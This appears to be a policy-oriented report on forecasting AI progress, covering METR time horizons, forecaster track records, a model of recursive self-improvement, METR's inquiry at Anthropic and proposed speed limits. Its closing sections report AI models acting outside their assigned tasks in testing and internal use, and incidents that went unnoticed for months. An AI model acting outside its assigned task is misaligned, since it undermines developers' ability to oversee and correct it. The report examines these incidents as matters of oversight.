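The larger ratios are probably too high. Naam derived the horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than using ones METR had measured. METR's highest *50%* horizon in November was 27 hours, on its newer tasks, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. In the worked example above, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If the same proportion held here, the gap with OpenAI would fall from 133 times to about 27, which is close to Naam's figure for matched models.

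METR's 80% horizons are also less reliable than its 50% horizons. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's curve has only two constants, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks. According to the analysis that compared four curves, the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. If they are ten times too long, most of Naam's 33-fold gap would come from the curve rather than the messiness of real work.

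A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. At the November pace, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. But four months is a very short period for estimating a trend, particularly if employees gave the models harder work as they improved.

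*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do. Developers sometimes also train models for the test. Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work directly by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria on average.

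A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer versions of both. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an official who relied on the index would have considered them interchangeable.

None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A model can meet most of the criteria for a report and still leave out the most important finding. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the main results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report would not reliably catch these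 faults.

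## How accurate have forecasters been?

A trend line predicts what will happen if AI keeps improving as it has. Forecasters can also use other information, such as companies' plans. Since 2022, several organisations have collected and scored forecasts about AI.

A forecaster can be wrong in two ways. Bias is error in one direction, such as expecting every advance too late. Scatter is error that changes direction unpredictably from one question to the next. The two add up as follows:

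average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Bias is the average error in the forecasts, and variance measures how widely the errors are scattered. If forecasters consistently predicted half of AI companies' actual revenue, a government could correct for this by doubling their forecasts. But it couldn't correct forecasts that were double the actual revenue as often as they were half of it, so it would have to plan for a wide range.

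### Benchmark scores

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. The respondents selected themselves, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

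| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck, since the benchmark was faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

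On average, the four forecasts were 6.6 percentage points too low. Adding 6.6 points to each would have reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only from about 12 points to 10, and would have made the FrontierMath and SWE-bench forecasts worse. This suggests that the errors were mostly scatter rather than a consistent underestimate, though four benchmarks are limited evidence.

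The Cybench forecast was too low partly because some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some expected models to climb quickly to about 90%, where benchmarks usually saturate. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate.

Forecasters who followed AI less closely had a clearer bias toward underestimating its progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters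 had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had assigned 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

These four misses are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they probably had one cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. The superforecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

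The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer and LEAP panellist Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. He reports that the best model scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, also well above average, but the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

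The panel's forecasts still lagged behind AI progress in spring 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, but at the pace METR measured in November, going from three hours to eight would take about five months.

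Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

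However, forecasters who discover a bias can overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and she then raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, as *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast, but it came from harder tasks, so it does not settle which forecast was better.

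### Scientific results

Forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate than forecasts about benchmarks. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the proof, and a computer had checked it. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

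LEAP's experts were closer, though they answered an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median probability as 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions that people had already solved and finding new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

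These errors were all in the same direction, but a score based only on early results can exaggerate a bias. Suppose there are 100 open problems, and AI has a 5% chance of solving each one in any year. A forecaster who knows this will give each problem a median date about 14 years away. After two years, AI will have solved about ten of them, all more than 11 years before their median dates. Anyone who scored only those ten forecasts would think the forecaster was badly biased.

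*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this problem and finds it in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 1.7% of the events were due to be settled after the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed how accurate the forecasts seemed. The AI Digest survey mostly avoids the problem because its questions had a fixed date. Todd's scoring is more exposed because some of the forecasts he looked at in October 2026 were for 2030 and beyond.

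The researchers' 2054 estimate was probably too late even allowing for this. If AI had the same chance of success every year, a median 30 years away would imply only about a 4% chance of success within 21 months. But nobody in 2024 could have known how much to correct the estimate. A planner who knew that researchers tended to predict dates that were too late might have chosen a date five or ten years earlier, which would still have been far too late.

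AI models also tend to predict scientific advances too late. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the median prediction ranged from four months late for one model to more than two years late for another. These figures may overstate the delay, because predictions could be checked only for advances that had already happened. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI is now nearly as good as skilled people. In a contest described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished slightly behind ten professionals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

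### Revenue, jobs and public concern

The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales.) The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew almost fivefold.

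Other forecasters also underestimated revenue the following year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed that figure by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may prove too high. Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate revenue, but their record is little guide to how much higher new forecasts should be.

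Forecasts of AI's wider effects had no such consistent bias. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd says they were right. Most expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Doubling every forecast of AI's effects to correct for the error in the revenue forecasts would have made the forecast of public concern less accurate.

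### Dangers

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels.

Forecasters often judge probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The three median forecasts score about 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts gave a government no more help than assuming even odds. Three questions are too few to measure skill.

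OpenAI would raise its risk level for weapons if a model helped experts invent a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents correctly thought the first unlikely, but their forecasts were wrong because they underestimated how much models would help beginners. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another study. This suggests a bias towards underestimating biological risk, but the evidence is thin, partly because OpenAI sets its own risk levels.

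A good record of forecasting rare catastrophes may be misleading. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% is right, but one who says 0% will have the better score until the disaster happens. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, so a government that chose between the two forecasters by their ten-year records would probably choose the wrong one.

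Good short-term forecasters don't agree about long-term risks either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the questions settled so far and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. Neither side in the dispute over extinction can therefore claim that the better forecasters support it, and nobody can yet tell whether forecasts of the worst dangers are systematically too high or too low, or just vary widely.

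### The AI 2027 scenario and company leaders

A few people expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, though their median dates were later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a development expected to take a year took about 18 months. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines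 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%.

They graded their own work, and the result depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%. By either figure, a scenario that many readers considered extreme came closer to what happened than the superforecasters' predictions about AI benchmarks did.

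Company leaders were too optimistic more often than any other group Todd examined. He suggests that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concludes that this didn't happen, although AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both predictions as misses. The ledger covers only prominent predictions, so it can't show how often company leaders are right in general.

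Anthropic's boldest prediction is still unresolved. In March 2025, the company said it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this about a 6% chance, mainly because it required much faster progress than the existing trends. Those trends implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and METR's November figure exceeded that even on harder tasks.

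Todd's comparison also has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a stake in showing that sceptics were wrong, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He does include his own misses. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three had outcomes within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

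### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasters disagree most about when AI will match people across most work, and no track record yet shows who is right. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to be able to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. Half of the experts' probability fell between 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

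The panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which may not be when it first exists. This kind of question is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report announced in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it misdescribed the answers to a similar question.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, expect much earlier dates, but even they differ widely. In August 2026, they estimated when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen until after October 2070.

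Revisions can reveal bias in a forecast before the outcome is known. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any evidence for it should already be in the forecast. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests bias. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and in August it moved again, to November 2027.

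The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's inquiry at Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by then at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. All of them now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

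## Could AI that does AI research break the trends?

The forecasters at AI Futures Project revised their dates so sharply in November 2026 because of evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Extending a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at a similar rate. That may stop being true once AI does much of the research, because each better model then speeds up the work on the next one. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems would build their successors without human researchers.

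### A model of the feedback loop

Let *A* be AI capability on a scale where doublings mean something, such as the time horizon. A simple model makes its growth rate depend on its own level:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *r* × *A*<sup>*k*</sup>

The constant *r* sets the starting pace, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling takes 2<sup>−*k*</sup> times as long as the one before. If *k* is zero, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *k* is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and if *k* is −0.2, about 15% more.

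The sign of *k* depends on whether better tools speed up research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose doubling AI's capability makes a company's research 50% faster, but the next doubling takes 30% more research because the easy ideas are gone. The next doubling will then take 1.3/1.5 as long as the last one, or 13% less time. If it takes 72% more research instead, it will take 15% longer.

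Small differences in *k* matter enormously when the first doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's latest figure:

| | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *k* = −0.2 | 24 months | 73 months | 30 years |
| *k* = 0 | 18 months | 36 months | 6 years |
| *k* = 0.2 | 14 months | 21 months | 26 months |

With *k* = 0.2, the doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.1, then 2.7, and so on. These times sum to 3.6/(1 − 2<sup>−0.2</sup>), or about 28 months, after which capability would in theory be infinite. In reality, some bottleneck would push *k* down to zero or below first, and the practical question is how capable AI would be by then.

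### Computing power, experiments and judgement

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take time and chips. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. The AI agents that help researchers also need chips, so they compete with the experiments for computing power.

Cotra uses these limits to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up, labour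 must speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is much more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with meetings, reading and thinking sped up as well as coding. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelvefold.

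Such self-reports are hard to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Controlled trials are better evidence, and one that METR ran in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that newer models seem to speed them up, but that the method has become unreliable because some developers didn't want to work without AI. They refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most.

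Judgement may be the slowest part of AI research to automate. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction, because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good. A company whose AI ran every experiment perfectly would still waste most of its computing time if the experiments were poorly chosen.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

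The best evidence about the loop comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

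METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast after October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

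METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that members of METR's team disagreed with each other on some points. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

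The range of estimates is too wide to say how strong the feedback is. Suppose that all the acceleration came from feedback, and that capability doubled three times between the two periods METR compared. The simple model then gives these results, again starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Acceleration | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until growth is infinite on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
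| 1.1 times | 3% shorter | almost 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 11% shorter | 34 months |
| 2 times | 21% shorter | 17 months |
| 2.9 times | 30% shorter | 12 months |

METR's public data fit both the top and bottom rows, even though a government could leave the top row to the next parliament and treat the bottom row as an emergency.

METR's private evidence may narrow this range, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they include its analysis of bottlenecks. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

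A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company declined, saying that disclosure could help other developers. The committee's chair replied in a letter of 4 December 2026, accepting the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

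In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

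The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

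### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI has published its own figures, without an equivalent outside investigation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company did not expect overall progress to increase as much, because research has many bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

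A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), tracked agent use, lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

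A 46% success rate on such tasks implies a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours that METR found for the best public models on checkable tasks. OpenAI's agents are therefore useful assistants that still often fail at ordinary research work. They are also expensive. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents, which would come to more than $8 million a year each. Few companies could give every researcher that much computing power without taking chips away from experiments.

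OpenAI's results and METR's can both be right. An agent that monitors training runs well may speed up a whole team by removing a tedious delay, even if it writes poor code for other parts of the system. But success rates on separate tasks do not give the overall rate of progress, which the feedback model depends on.

### What forecasters expected

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether automated research would suddenly accelerate AI progress. They asked eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and its new algorithms need only half as much compute for the same result, effective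 compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When participants were asked to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups thought that success on day-long research tasks would provide little information, mostly because they already expected it by 2027.

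Testing AI on month-long research projects might therefore resolve much of the disagreement about acceleration, but the disagreement about consequences would remain. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The survey had only 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the questions differently from others, so the medians could easily have been higher or lower.

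The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 is much bolder. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to estimate when, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones:

| Method | Estimated date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
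| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

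The five methods agree more closely than forecasts of this kind usually do, but they are not independent, because they rely on METR's one investigation and on Anthropic's data about itself. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. They also published quickly, expected that their modelling might contain errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been so wrong. One report moved the forecast by more than a year, and the next could move it back. Still, a government does not need to believe the date to plan for it. Even a one in five chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027 would matter, because most laws would take well beyond that date to pass and implement.

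### Research before release

Most proposed regulation takes effect when a company releases a model, but the feedback loop starts earlier, when the company uses the model internally. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a model kept internal for four months may have helped to build one twice as capable by the time a regulator tests it. Regulation triggered by release would also miss any model that a developer never releases, even if it is the developer's best.

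Outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress if they see only public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear when METR's chart includes internal models. A law meant to catch self-improvement would have to cover what companies do with models internally and let someone outside the company see it.

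Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that companies could report: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's first figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure depends on what counts as leading, and Anthropic does the counting, so for now it is mainly useful as a baseline for later figures.

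### Speed limits

In his November essay, Amodei made "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" one of five principles for legislation. One such limit he proposes is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve its successors.

The feedback model shows roughly what such a wait would do. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and researchers may use only models at least three months old, while work continues in the meantime. Capability then grows about 12-fold in the first year instead of 17-fold, a delay of around five weeks. After two years it has grown about 900-fold instead of 21,000-fold, a delay of a little over three months. Growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the models doing the research are always three months out of date. The wait makes the worst case less extreme but causes little delay at first, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate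 of about two months. Lifland and colleagues want much more than this, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers.

The main reason not to limit automated research too tightly, given by OpenAI, is that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, secure critical infrastructure and build defences against dangerous agents. A limit meant to allow more time for this work might therefore hold it back. OpenAI does not conclude that rapid self-improvement is desirable, and wants the decision to depend on human control and democratic choice. A law could exempt safety research, but the exemption would be hard to police because some advances, such as a better method for finding errors in training, make a model both safer and more capable.

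Another objection, which applies to any slowdown, is that a limit on American companies alone would shrink their lead over foreign competitors. A limit would also burden companies and their customers without preventing anything if a lack of judgement or chips is about to slow the loop anyway.

Enforcement depends on how legislators define the limit. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, since programmers have used automatic tools for decades. A cap on the rate of progress would be very hard to apply, because estimates by careful analysts with inside access range from 1.1 to 2.9 for the same company. A waiting period would not require measuring that rate. An embedded evaluator would need to know when a model finished training and when researchers began to use it, and computer logs record both. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to need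 the wait.

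## Do developers see further, and do they act on it?

Much of the important information about a frontier model belongs to the company that developed it, including the logs that would show whether the company kept to a waiting period. Leaving decisions to developers makes sense only if they foresee what their models will do, or at least find out before others do, and then act on what they learn even when that means losing money or their lead over rivals.

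### What only developers can see

A developer knows about its unreleased models, while outsiders must judge its progress from public ones. The developer also has training curves, which record how loss and test scores change during a run. Long before training ends, staff can compare these curves with their forecasts and see whether an ability is rising steadily or has just jumped, whereas someone who receives only the finished model sees only the final score.

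An AI company's employees are the first to use its models, and they assign them long, untidy tasks that tests rarely reproduce. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it added a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the company later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so an outside tester who had only the final version, which Anthropic called "greatly improved", would have missed most of this behaviour.

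Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, and that the cost of computing power was also limiting their work (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

All this helps a developer learn what current AI can do before anyone else does. It has not obviously made companies good at predicting the next model, since their leaders were too optimistic more often than any other group in Todd's comparison of forecasts. But leaders have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, so their staff's private forecasts may be better.

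### Was Mythos Preview's hacking ability foreseen?

Anthropic had expected danger since 2023 without knowing what form it would take. In Amodei's account, the first danger to appear was hacking. He described Mythos Preview as the "discovery" that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to hack, but it may still have been able to foresee that the model would be good at it, because models' hacking scores had been rising quickly along with their coding skill. According to AISI, the best models two years before Mythos Preview could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

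Both Anthropic and a government institute could therefore foresee the direction of progress. It is much less clear whether Anthropic foresaw the size of the jump. Amodei was writing after the fact, and he cited no forecast made before training that would show how much improvement Anthropic expected. OpenAI recorded such a forecast for GPT-4's programming scores. The word "discovery" suggests that Anthropic expected less improvement than it got.

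### Seven months in the records

In 2026, AI systems from several companies acted outside their assigned tasks during tests, and some cases went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic disclosed four cases, including one from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February and didn't find the case until August, after customers had been using the model for about six months.

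Anthropic already had the evidence but did not find it at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did. That search missed a group of transcripts, which staff found only while collecting material to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

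A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years to read them. Developers therefore depend on AI to review what their AI has done, and they can have the data without knowing what is in it. In this case, preparing for an outside check led the company to find something it had missed on its own.

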